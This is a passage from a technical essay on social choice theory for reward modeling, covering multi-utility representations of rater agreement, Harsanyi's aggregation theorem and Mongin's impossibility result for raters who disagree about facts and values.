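This set contains the whole order, because $p \succsim q$ holds exactly when $p - q$ is in $C$. To see why, suppose that $p - q = \lambda(r - s)$ for some other pair with $r \succsim s$. Rearranging gives $p + \lambda s = q + \lambda r$. After division by $1 + \lambda$, both sides are lotteries, and independence gives

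$$\tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}p + \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}s = \tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}q + \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}r \succsim \tfrac{1}{1+\lambda}q + \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}s.$$

The first and last lotteries share the component $s$. Dubra and colleagues show that the two axioms together let us cancel it, which leaves $p \succsim q$.

The set $C$ is also a convex cone, because we can scale preferred trades up or down and add them. If $p \succsim q$ and $r \succsim s$, then applying independence twice shows that an even mixture of $p$ and $r$ is at least as good as an even mixture of $q$ and $s$. Continuity ensures that $C$ contains its boundary.

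Now treat a utility function as a list of $m$ numbers, so that $u \cdot (p-q)$ is the gain in expected utility from trading $q$ for $p$. The dual cone consists of the utilities for which no preferred trade is a loss:

$$C^* = \{u : u \cdot v \ge 0 \text{ for every } v \in C\}.$$

If $p \succsim q$, then every utility in $C^*$ gives $p$ at least as high an expected utility as $q$, by the definition of $C^*$. If $p \succsim q$ does not hold, $p - q$ lies outside $C$. Because $C$ is a closed convex cone, some plane through the origin has $C$ on one side and $p - q$ strictly on the other. The direction perpendicular to that plane, pointing toward $C$, is a utility in $C^*$ that gives $p$ a lower expected utility than $q$. The utilities in $C^*$ therefore represent the order exactly. If the order is complete and not all lotteries tie, $C$ is half the space of differences and only one utility remains,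 up to its scale and zero point, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theorem.

With J, K and L, the three entries of each difference add up to zero, so the differences lie in a plane, and $C$ is a wedge. One edge is the trade of L for a lottery with 40% J and 60% K, which leaves the first rater indifferent. The other is the trade of L for 60% J and 40% K, which leaves the second rater indifferent. Every trade that neither rater opposes is a combination of these two. We can therefore describe the order either by the preferred trades along the wedge's edges or by the raters' utilities, which define its sides.

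*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) uses the fact that a cone generated by finitely many trades contains its boundary. An order that consists of a finite record of comparisons and everything independence implies from them therefore satisfies continuity.

### What the order does not record

Many different sets of utilities represent the same order. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same order exactly when they generate the same closed cone. This cone consists of all weighted sums, with nonnegative weights, of the set's utilities and constant functions, along with all limits of such sums.

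Adding a rater whose utilities are a weighted average of the other raters' utilities therefore doesn't change the unanimity order. Suppose a fourth rater joins whose utilities are halfway between Ann's and Ben's: 5 for A, 6 for B, 4.5 for C and 2 for D. Whenever Ann and Ben both find one policy at least as good as another, so does the fourth rater. The order also stays the same if a thousand people with Ann's exact utilities join, or if we multiply Ben's utilities by a hundred.

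The unanimity order therefore doesn't determine who holds each view or how many raters do. It can be the same whether A has two supporters or two thousand, and adding a rater whose views lie between those of others doesn't change it. The order depends only on the outer boundary of opinion. No rule that uses only the unanimity order can follow the majority or maximize average utility, because groups with opposite majorities and opposite averages can have the same order. The order's advantage is that it doesn't require a common scale for different people's utilities.

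Cal ranks the four responses the same way Ann does, so removing him wouldn't change the order over single responses. But it would change the order over policies, which can be lotteries over responses. He is the only rater who prefers an even mixture of B and D to always giving C, so without him the order would rank C above the mixture.

Weymark's conditions for rankings single out the unanimity order more firmly than axioms for lotteries do. In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) lets the group's ranking of two options depend on the raters' utilities for them, not just on who prefers which. He shows that the Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the independence and continuity axioms for lotteries then require the group to rank options by unanimity across some set of weightings of the raters. The set can contain every weighting, which gives the unanimity order,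 a single weighting, which gives a complete ranking by weighted sum, or something in between. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cal's utilities are on a common scale and each rater must have at least a fifth of the total weight, A ranks above D under every permitted weighting but remains unranked against B and C. This set of weightings is symmetric, which is all that treating the raters alike requires.

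Danan's framework also covers raters whose own preferences have gaps. Each such rater has a set of utilities instead of one, and the unanimity order requires agreement across all the utilities in all the sets. Danan proves that when raters may have incomplete preferences, no rule can always produce a complete ranking and also satisfy four conditions: independence for lotteries, independence of irrelevant alternatives, treating options as tied when all raters do, and not treating everything as tied. Developers who think individual raters are sometimes undecided therefore have a reason to accept gaps in the group ranking, even if they reject giving every rater a veto.

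All of these results assume that the raters agree on the probabilities. That is reasonable when the lottery is the policy's own random draw, but representing raters who disagree about facts requires sets of beliefs as well as utilities.

### How many utilities an order needs

Because some raters are redundant, a few utilities might be enough to represent the order. Drago and colleagues prove that, for rankings without lotteries, the minimum number of utilities in a multi-utility representation is the order dimension. This is the smallest number of complete rankings whose intersection is the given order.

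The car example has an order dimension of two. One complete ranking is not enough because it would have to place A, which the order leaves unranked, but Ann's and Ben's rankings together reproduce the order. Even if raters disagree about every pair among a hundred responses, two utilities suffice, one that ranks the responses in any order and one that reverses it.

Partial agreement can require more utilities. Suppose there are three strong responses $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and three weak ones $w_1, w_2, w_3$. Each $w_i$ ranks below the two strong responses other than $s_i$, and no other pair is ranked. To keep $w_i$ and $s_i$ unranked, some utility must put $w_i$ above $s_i$. No utility can do this for two pairs at once. If $u$ did it for the first two pairs, then $u(w_1) > u(s_1) \ge u(w_2) > u(s_2) \ge u(w_1)$, which is a contradiction. The order therefore needs three utilities, and the same pattern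 with $n$ pairs needs $n$.

Drago and colleagues show that finding a smallest set of utilities is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every order unless P equals NP. Even checking whether three utilities suffice is NP-hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum size within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ for $n$ responses, for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

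Drago and colleagues offer a fast method that can produce more utilities than necessary. It produces as many as the order's width, which is the size of the largest collection of responses in which no two are ranked. The method splits the responses into that many chains, each fully ranked, and builds one complete ranking per chain, placing the chain's members above everything they are unranked against. In the car example, the chains are A alone and B, C, D. The first yields the ranking A, B, C, D, and the second yields B, C, D, A. These are the rankings that Ann and Ben gave. However, if there are a hundred responses and no two are ranked, the method produces a hundred utilities when two would be enough.

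Allowing lotteries can increase the number of utilities needed to represent an order, but it makes redundant utilities easier to find. The car example requires all three raters' utilities once policies are included, because none is a weighted sum of the other two plus a constant. Linear programming can test for such a sum in polynomial time, so a developer who knows the raters' utilities can discard redundant ones one at a time. The hard problem arises when the developer has only the rankings and can choose the utilities freely. Fitting utilities to noisy comparisons is a separate statistical problem.

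### Infinite sets of outcomes

A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so the proof above applies. Theorists sometimes idealize responses as points in an infinite set. In that setting, the representation can fail even when the order satisfies natural versions of the axioms.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) shows that, in its setting, independence and a standard continuity axiom guarantee a multi-utility representation if the space of lotteries has countable dimension. In every space of uncountable dimension, some order satisfies both axioms but has no such representation.

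Their counterexample adapts a construction by Victor Klee. It uses a trade $t_0$ and an infinite collection of further trades, none of which is a combination of $t_0$ and the others. For every group of $n$ further trades, $t_0$ plus $1/n^2$ times the group's sum counts as an improvement. No combination of these improvements equals $t_0$, since every such combination contains some of the further trades. An exact representation therefore needs a utility that gives every improvement a nonnegative value and $t_0$ a negative one. If the utility is scaled so that $t_0$ has value $-1$, any $n$ of the further trades must have a total value of at least $n^2$.

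If the collection is countable, we can number the further trades and give the $k$-th a value of $2k-1$, since any $n$ different odd positive numbers add up to at least $n^2$. If the collection is uncountable, infinitely many of its trades must have values below some common bound $N$, and any group of more than $N$ of these has too small a total. No suitable utility exists in this case, so every utility that respects the order also approves $t_0$, and unanimity adds a preference that the order does not contain.

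Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, finds the same boundary for lotteries with finitely many possible results, under a stronger continuity axiom. The representation theorem holds if the set of outcomes is countable and fails if it is uncountable, which answers a question Dubra and colleagues had left open. Their theorem holds for uncountable compact spaces because its continuity axiom uses the distance between outcomes. If one outcome approaches another, the lottery that gives it for certain approaches the other's lottery too, and the order must respect that limit. Leonetti's axiom does not use this distance, so it excludes fewer orders.

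McCarthy and colleagues also give a condition that, together with independence and their continuity axiom, restores the representation in uncountable dimension. The order must contain a countable list of preferences such that every other preference is at most finitely many times as strong as one on the list. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

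## Harsanyi's theorem and the weights behind a single score

A scalar reward ranks every pair of policies, including pairs that the unanimity order leaves unranked. The economist John Harsanyi showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that if such a ranking never contradicts the raters' shared preferences, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the raters' utilities.

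### The theorem and its proof

Harsanyi assumed that each rater ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group respects the Pareto principle: if every rater finds lottery $p$ at least as good as $q$, so does the group. The raters must also agree on the probabilities, or the theorem no longer holds in general. Write $u_i$ for rater $i$'s utility function and $u_0$ for the group's. As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the result, a group that maximizes expected utility satisfies the Pareto principle if and only if

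$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0.$$

The constant $\gamma$ only moves the zero point. If the group must also strictly prefer $p$ whenever some rater does and nobody objects, every $\theta_i$ can be positive.

One direction is immediate, since a trade that lowers no rater's expected utility cannot lower a sum of those utilities with nonnegative weights. The other direction uses the same kind of separation argument as the multi-utility theorem, but applies it to utilities instead of trades. The functions of the form on the right-hand side make up a closed convex cone. If $u_0$ lies outside it, there is a vector $v$, with one entry for each response, such that $f \cdot v \ge 0$ for every $f$ in the cone but $u_0 \cdot v < 0$. The cone contains all constant functions, positive and negative, so the entries of $v$ must add up to zero. Adding a small enough positive multiple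 of $v$ to the uniform lottery over responses therefore gives another lottery. This change lowers no rater's expected utility, because each $u_i$ is in the cone, but it lowers the group's, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

The theorem excludes some scores that agree with the raters' unanimous ranking. Suppose a reward model's scores do agree, with 10 for B, 9 for C and 0 for D. A policy that gives B 70% of the time and D 30% of the time has an expected reward of 7, so the model ranks it below always giving C, which has a reward of 9. But Ann's expected utility is 4.2 from the mixture and 4 from C, Ben's is 5.4 against 5, and Cal's is 5.2 against 3. All three prefer the mixture, and any weighted sum of their utilities would also rank it above C.

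A group can avoid the weighted sum by giving up expected utility. In the earlier example, response J is worth 10 to one rater and 0 to the other, and response K is the reverse. An equally weighted sum ranks J, K and a coin toss between them equally. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, and a rule that maximizes the worst-off rater's expected utility ranks it above J and K. That ranking violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. A scalar reward model ranks policies by expected reward, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to it.

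### Which weights put A first

In the car example, moving from B to A changes Ann's utility by +4, Ben's by −6 and Cal's by +3. With a weight of 1 each, the sum rises by 1, so A ranks first. If Ben's weight is instead $b$, the change is $7 - 6b$, so B overtakes A once $b$ exceeds 7/6. C overtakes A above $b = 2.6$, and D above $b = 4.75$. B, C and D keep their order throughout. Each position A could take without overruling a unanimous preference therefore corresponds to a range of weights for Ben.

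Conversely, with these three raters and four responses, the gaps between any four rewards determine the weights. The table gives each rater's share of the total weight under four ways of scoring, on the utility scales used so far.

| Source of the scores | Ann | Ben | Cal | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 33% | 33% | 33% | A |
| Copeland scores (3, 2, 1, 0) | 47% | 7% | 47% | A |
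| Bradley-Terry fit to all comparisons | 35% | 45% | 20% | B |
| Each rater's utilities rescaled to 0–1, then added | 26% | 44% | 29% | B |

Nobody chose the weights in the Copeland and Bradley-Terry rows. Ann and Cal rank the responses identically, so their labels are identical, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives Ann nearly twice Cal's weight. The labels record only rankings, so this difference comes from how the fit happens to space its rewards. The weights are positive here, but the loss function does not guarantee that.

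Once everyone's scale is fixed, the weights are unique only if no rater's utilities are a linear combination of the others' plus a constant (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). For example, if a fourth rater's utilities lie halfway between Ann's and Ben's, we can move weight from that rater to Ann and Ben in equal parts without changing the group's ranking.

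### Comparing utilities between raters

The unit of each rater's utilities is arbitrary. If we double all of Ben's utilities and halve his weight, the group's ranking stays the same. The threshold of 7/6 therefore has no meaning until someone decides how much a unit of Ben's utility is worth in units of Ann's and Cal's. Choosing the weights is the same decision as choosing a common scale. Hilary Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that we can even choose the units so that the weights disappear from the formula.

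The last row of the table uses a common proposal for that decision, relative utilitarianism, which sets each rater's worst response to 0 and best to 1. Ben's utilities have the narrowest range, so rescaling magnifies his objection. Moving from B to A, Ann gains 0.4 and Cal gains 0.33, but Ben loses 1. The outcome also depends on which responses the developer includes. If we add an insulting response that Ben values at −6 and Ann and Cal value at 1, Ben's range doubles and his loss shrinks to 0.5. A then moves ahead of B, even though no rater has changed their view of either response.

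Other proposals look for a unit in people's experience. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends Francis Edgeworth's idea of counting the smallest increases in happiness that a person can perceive. Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of becoming each member of society and taking on that person's tastes. An observer who maximizes expected utility would then rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities. But the observer must be able to compare being Ann with A to being Ben with B. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2016) doubt that anyone can adopt another person's preferences so completely.

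Reward modeling often sets the unit of utility by how random people's choices are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason to train on average utility, though they acknowledge that their utilities concern sure outcomes and not lotteries. Their model assumes the same amount of noise in every rater's choices, so a given utility gap makes every rater equally likely to pick the better response. A rater who chooses consistently therefore counts as caring more than one who wavers, even if the second rater is only less attentive.

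Even on that scale, the standard loss does not weight raters equally. Suppose that each rater's utility is linear in the response's features, with coefficients $\beta_i$, and that the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution centered on zero. Aouad and colleagues prove that the fitted coefficients are then proportional to the average of $w_i\beta_i$ over raters, where $w_i$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all pairs and $p$ is rater $i$'s chance of choosing the first response. The weight $w_i$ is 1/4 for a rater who chooses at random and close to zero for one who is sure. If utility gaps have a standard deviation of 5 for one rater and 1 for another, the first rater's weight is a little over a third of the second's. The weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the strength of a rater's preferences, so the rater's total influence levels off instead of vanishing.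 Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that the loss ignores the most decided raters in the limit.

Harsanyi's theorem allows the weights to change from one prompt to the next if we apply it to each prompt separately, but the result can be worse for everyone. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, one response gives Ann a gain of 3 and the other gives Ben a gain of 1. On the second, one response gives Ann a gain of 1 and the other gives Ben a gain of 3. If Ben has four times Ann's weight on the first prompt and a quarter of it on the second, the weighted score favors Ben's response on the first and Ann's on the second. Each of them gains 1 when both could have gained 3. If we treat the whole policy as a single lottery over prompts and responses, the theorem gives each rater one weight for all prompts.

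In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) obtains constant weights another way, by studying rules that produce a group ranking for every possible list of individual utilities. If the ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two, Harsanyi's other conditions imply that the same weights apply to every list. If the rule must also treat people alike, the weights are equal. However, such a rule takes the utility numbers as given, so equal weights favor A if Ben's loss is 6, but B if we double his utility numbers and the same loss becomes 12.

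### The dispute over utilitarianism

Harsanyi presented his theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen replied that it established only that the formula is linear. The utilities in the formula describe choices between gambles, and the theorem doesn't connect them with well-being. Suppose Ann's well-being is the square of her utility, which makes it 100 for A, 36 for B, 16 for C and 0 for D. Her choices are the same as before, but the formula now adds the square root of her well-being, so an extra unit of well-being counts for less when she is already well off, which classical utilitarians would reject.

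Weymark took the objection further in 1991. Any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences, so whether the group's formula looks linear depends on how we choose to write utilities down. Harsanyi rejected the objection because he thought Sen would act on the same weighted sum and merely refuse to call its terms welfare. He dismissed this as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation."

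Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being had a scale independent of choices between gambles. She argues that before decision theory, the meaning of "well-being" did not determine whether the step from C to B is larger for Ann than the step from B to A. On this view, Harsanyi was free to use gambles to compare the steps, and the remaining dispute is about what "well-being" means.

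Fleurbaey and Mongin instead grant Sen an independent scale. They imagine an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by total well-being, $w_1 + \dots + w_n$, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then represents the same ranking by a second sum, this time of utilities. Since each person's utility increases with his or her well-being,

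$$f(w_1 + \dots + w_n) = f_1(w_1) + \dots + f_n(w_n)$$

for some increasing functions. Moving a unit of well-being from Ben to Ann leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so Ann's term must rise by exactly as much as Ben's falls, whatever levels they start from. If people's well-being can vary independently enough, this is possible only when all the functions are straight lines with the same slope. Each person's utility is then the same as his or her well-being, up to the choice of unit and zero point.

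This argument depends on the assumption that total well-being extends to lotteries in Harsanyi's way, which someone who shares Diamond's worry about fairness can reject. Neither defense establishes equal weights. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that unequal weights are a weakness for utilitarians. For a reward model, the formula holds whether or not its terms measure welfare.

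### Groups that may leave gaps

Danan and colleagues drop the requirement that preferences be complete, for the group and for the raters. Each rater now has a set of utility functions that must all agree, and so does the group. If finitely many utilities and their mixtures make up each rater's set, the Pareto principle holds exactly when every utility $u_0$ in the group's set has the form

$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0,$$

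for some choice of one $u_i$ from each rater's set. For more general sets, Danan and colleagues need an additional technical condition, without which some group utilities are only limits of such sums.

The theorem restricts what the group's set may contain but does not require any particular sum. The group can keep just one, and its preferences can then be more complete than any member's. Suppose two new raters each have the same two utility functions, $u$ and $v$. $u$ gives A 10, B 6 and D 0, while $v$ gives A 6, B 10 and D 0. Because $u$ and $v$ disagree about A and B, neither rater ranks one above the other. A group whose only utility is $u$ ranks A above B, yet it still satisfies the Pareto principle.

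To prevent this, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) propose a dual principle in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*. If no rater finds X at least as good as Y, the group must not either. Neither of the two raters finds A at least as good as B, because $v$ scores A below B, so the group can't rank A above B. It can't rank B above A either, because $u$ scores B below A.

Their theorem assumes that all utilities of all raters strictly rank at least one pair of responses the same way, as they do A and D here. The dual principle then holds if and only if, however we pick one utility from each rater's set, the group's set contains a weighted sum of those utilities, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. If we pick $u$ for both raters, the group's set must therefore contain $u$, up to unit and zero point, and the same is true of $v$. If the group also satisfies the ordinary Pareto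 principle and all raters have the same set, the group must adopt that set.

The dual principle protects raters' indecision, but not a dissenting rater's preferences. Ann, Ben and Cal have one utility function each, so there is only one way to pick a function for each rater, and a single weighted sum satisfies the principle even if all the weight is on Ann. When every rater is decided, the principle only requires the group to follow strict preferences that all of them share. A developer who wants to leave A and B unranked needs another reason, such as Weymark's conditions on rankings or the lack of a justified common scale.

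### Choosing the weights or leaving them open

Harsanyi's theorem gives developers a reason to choose weights openly. A scalar reward that respects unanimous preferences over lotteries implicitly weights raters' utilities, and people can't debate those weights unless they can see them. A developer who wants equal weights can also use a loss that comes closer to them. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues, which scores the reward model only on whether it predicts each choice correctly, recovers the ranking by average utility if raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with AI personas based on real people, its ranking disagreed with the ranking by true average utility on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard loss.

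Weights still matter when responses are left unranked, because the language model needs a policy, and every undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of the raters' expected utilities with nonnegative weights. This follows because policies can mix responses, so the combinations of expected utility they can give the raters form a convex set. If Ann and Cal count equally, always giving B is optimal only when Ben's weight is at least 7/6 of theirs, and an even mixture of A and B is optimal only when it is exactly 7/6.

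The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem to argue that an AI should put people's utilities on a common scale and add them, because any alternative can lead to a choice that is bad for everyone. The theorem supports adding utilities but doesn't determine which scale to use. In the car example, adding the original utilities puts A first, while rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 before adding puts B first, and neither choice is bad for everyone.

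That is also the reason to leave the weights open. A developer can record the range of weights that people find defensible and rank two responses only when every weighting in that range puts them in the same order. Suppose people accept the original scales, agree that Ann and Cal should count equally, and disagree about whether Ben should count half as much as either of them or twice as much. A then ranks above C and D, and the group ranks every pair except A and B, which is five of the six pairs, compared with three under the unanimity order.

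People who agree on equal weights and a common scale may still disagree about inequality. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) represents such disagreement by a set of formulas that each sum a concave function of people's utilities. If A has the higher plain sum, 20 to 19, but B has the higher sum of square roots, about 7.5 to 6.3, a group that accepts both formulas leaves the pair unranked.

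Danan proposes a two-stage procedure that reaches a decision without choosing a single weighting of the raters. The group first applies a partial order based on a set of weightings. If that order doesn't rank two options, the group uses a fallback, a complete ranking that scores each option by its lowest weighted sum over the same set. If each rater must have at least a fifth of the total weight, A's lowest score is 4, when Ben has three fifths, and B's is 6.2, so the fallback chooses B. The fallback ranking violates independence, so mixing the same third policy into two others can reverse their ranking.

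## Mongin's impossibility: raters who disagree about facts as well as values

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the raters agree on probabilities. But raters often have to guess what will happen if the user follows a response, and their guesses may differ. Two raters can then choose the same response for opposite reasons.

Suppose a user asks whether a town should build a bypass. One response recommends building it, and the other stays neutral. Mia owns a shop in the town center, and Ned owns one at the edge. The bypass will move trade to either the center or the edge, but nobody knows which. The shopkeeper who gets the trade gains 9 units of utility, and the other loses 11. After a neutral response, the town builds nothing and both get 0.

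| Rater | Utility if trade moves to the center | Utility if trade moves to the edge | Rater's probability for the center | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 9 | −11 | 0.9 | 7 |
| Ned | −11 | 9 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Equally weighted sum | −2 | −2 | | |

Each rater expects $0.9 \times 9 - 0.1 \times 11 = 7$, so both choose the recommendation. But if they share a scale and count equally, their total is −2 wherever the trade goes, so the group would reject the recommendation whatever it believed about trade. If Mia and Ned both thought trade was equally likely to go to either place, each would expect −1 and choose the neutral response.

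### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity spurious when it exists only because opposite beliefs and opposite values cancel out. In his example, a bridge would connect a poor country to a richer neighbor. One group in the poor country wants to be rid of the traditional way of life and expects the bridge to destroy it. Everyone else wants to keep that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin denies that their agreement gives an international funder a reason to build it. He argues that a bare preference is not a reason, so the funder must look at the reasons behind the preferences, and those reasons conflict.

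Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make a narrower claim about two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure he will win. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the agreement, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

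Mongin thinks that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose the bridge will definitely destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes. This extension is less persuasive, because many ordinary compromises have the same form. No later discovery will show that either group was mistaken, whereas in the bypass case one of the two raters is certain to lose 11.

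Even small differences in belief can produce spurious unanimity. Suppose Mia thinks that rain has a 30% chance and Ned thinks 20%, and both accept that a spinner has a one-third chance of landing on red. Mia then gives the event "it rains, or it stays dry and the spinner lands on red" a probability of about 53%, and Ned gives it about 47%. Suppose they also rank two prizes in opposite ways, and one bet gives Mia's favorite if the event happens and Ned's if it doesn't. Both prefer this bet to one with the prizes swapped, because each thinks it is more likely to give their own favorite. Mongin shows that, under Leonard Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty, infinitely many such pairs of bets exist whenever two people have different beliefs and rank some two outcomes oppositely. Real responses are rarely bets built for this purpose, so the result doesn't show how often spurious unanimity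 occurs in rating data.

### What Hylland, Zeckhauser and Mongin proved

Subjective expected utility is the theory that a person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, using his or her own probabilities and utilities. If option $f$ leads to outcome $f(s)$ in state $s$, its value to rater $i$ is

$$U_i(f) = \sum_s p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s)).$$

Suppose a group wants to rank options using one belief $p_0$ and one utility function $u_0$, while following the raters' shared preferences. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that the group's belief depends only on the raters' beliefs, that its values depend only on the raters' values, that the rule for combining beliefs respects unanimity, and that the group's choices are Pareto optimal. They proved that the group's belief must then come from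 a single rater.

Their theorem leaves open whether a procedure that considers beliefs and values together could do better. In 1995, Mongin proved from Savage's axioms that it could not. His paper *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives simpler proofs for a setting with finitely many states, where the outcome in each state may be a lottery.

The theorem requires raters to differ enough. Their beliefs are independent if no rater's probabilities are a linear combination of the others'. This is possible only if there are at least as many states as raters. Their utilities are independent if no rater's utility function is a linear combination of the others' plus a constant. Arrow's weak Pareto principle applies only when every rater strictly prefers one option to another. The strong Pareto principle also requires the group to be indifferent when every rater is, and to prefer X to Y whenever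 at least one rater does and no rater prefers Y.

| Raters have | Weak Pareto principle | Strong Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|
| Independent beliefs | Group adopts one rater's utilities | Impossible unless all utilities are the same or exactly opposite, up to scale and zero point |
| Independent utilities | Group adopts one rater's beliefs | Impossible unless all raters have the same beliefs |
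| Both | Group adopts one rater's entire ranking | Impossible |

Mongin's impossibility applies to two raters if their beliefs differ and their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposite, up to scale and zero point. Mia and Ned meet these conditions. If the group adopts Mia's ranking, it satisfies the weak principle because it follows every preference she shares with Ned. But it violates the strong principle, which requires the group to side with Ned whenever Mia is indifferent and he is not.

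### The proof for two raters

Set the utility of building nothing to zero for everyone. By the argument behind Harsanyi's theorem, the Pareto principle implies that $U_0 = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2$ for some nonnegative weights. Consider an option that gives outcome $x$ in state $s$ and leads to nothing being built in every other state. For this option, the equation becomes

$$p_0(s)u_0(x) = a_1p_1(s)u_1(x) + a_2p_2(s)u_2(x).$$

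For an option that gives $x$ in every state, it becomes $u_0(x) = a_1u_1(x) + a_2u_2(x)$. Multiplying this second equation by $p_0(s)$ and subtracting the first gives

$$a_1\big[p_0(s)-p_1(s)\big]u_1(x) + a_2\big[p_0(s)-p_2(s)\big]u_2(x) = 0.$$

Since this holds for every outcome $x$ and neither utility function is a multiple of the other, both coefficients must be zero in every state. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ were both positive, $p_0$ would have to equal both $p_1$ and $p_2$, but $p_1$ and $p_2$ differ. One weight is therefore zero, and the group has the other rater's belief and utilities. The strong Pareto principle requires both weights to be positive, so no ranking satisfies it.

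Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a two-person version in 1989. When two people disagree about both probabilities and values, the only subjective expected utility rankings that extend their shared strict preferences are their own. If raters agree about probabilities, a developer can fill the gaps in the unanimity order with any of a continuous range of weighted sums of their utilities. But with Mia and Ned, a developer who wants a ranking based on one set of probabilities and one set of values must choose Mia's or Ned's.

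A larger group may have more choice if its members' beliefs and values are not independent. Suppose two more raters join, one with Mia's belief and Ned's values and the other with Ned's belief and Mia's values. The sum of all four expected utilities is

$$\sum_s \big(p_M(s)+p_N(s)\big)\big(u_M(f(s))+u_N(f(s))\big),$$

where the subscripts stand for Mia and Ned. This is twice the expected utility that results from averaging their beliefs and adding their utilities. It ranks options by one belief and one utility function, satisfies the strong Pareto principle and has no dictator. The newcomers also end the spurious agreement, because each expects −9 from the recommendation.

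The same holds approximately in a large pool if raters' beliefs are uncorrelated with their values. The average of their expected utilities is then close to the expected utility calculated from the average belief and the average utility function. The approximation fails under wishful thinking, because raters who expect the outcomes they want, as Mia and Ned do, have beliefs that are correlated with their values.

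### What a scalar reward gives up

A scalar reward can follow Mia and Ned's shared preference without ignoring either of them, because its scores need not come from a single belief. If each response's reward is the sum of the two raters' expected utilities, the recommendation scores 14 and the neutral response 0. By Harsanyi's theorem, this reward respects every preference over policies that the two raters share.

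However, the value of an outcome in the sum depends on the state. Mia's utilities count nine times as much as Ned's if trade moves to the center, because she gave that state nine times the probability he did, and his count nine times as much as hers if trade moves to the edge.

Suppose the town learns where the trade will go, and the developer asks Mia and Ned to score the responses again. The recommendation's total falls from 14 to −2 in either case. The developer could keep the original ranking by giving nine times as much weight to the rater who had guessed correctly, but a correct guess about trade is a poor reason to count one shopkeeper's interests more.

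Some decision theorists let the value of an outcome depend on the state, since money, for instance, may be worth less to someone about to die. Mongin confirms that the impossibility disappears if this dependence is unrestricted, because the sum of expected utilities then qualifies as a rational group ranking. But preferences then no longer reveal beliefs, because doubling a state's probability relative to the others and halving all the utilities in that state leaves every choice the same.

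Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed recovering beliefs by asking people what they would prefer if they held some stated probabilities. When the group must also respect agreement on these hypothetical preferences, much of the impossibility returns. For two raters, Mongin proves that in each state either the group's probability matches one of theirs, or the group and both raters have the same utilities up to scale and zero point. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) likewise finds that a compromise between two people exists only under very restrictive conditions. With three raters, Mongin constructs a compromise that copies nobody's beliefs or utilities, but the construction requires the raters' utilities to be linearly dependent in every state.

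### Following agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues keep a single belief and a single utility function for the group but weaken the Pareto principle. Their version applies only to lotteries, which they define as options for which all raters agree on the probability of each outcome. If every rater is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too.

The principle holds exactly when the group's utility function is a linear combination of the raters' utility functions and its belief is a linear combination of their beliefs, with belief coefficients that sum to one. The result about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, since raters agree on the probabilities in a lottery. The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the principle does not mention the group's belief.

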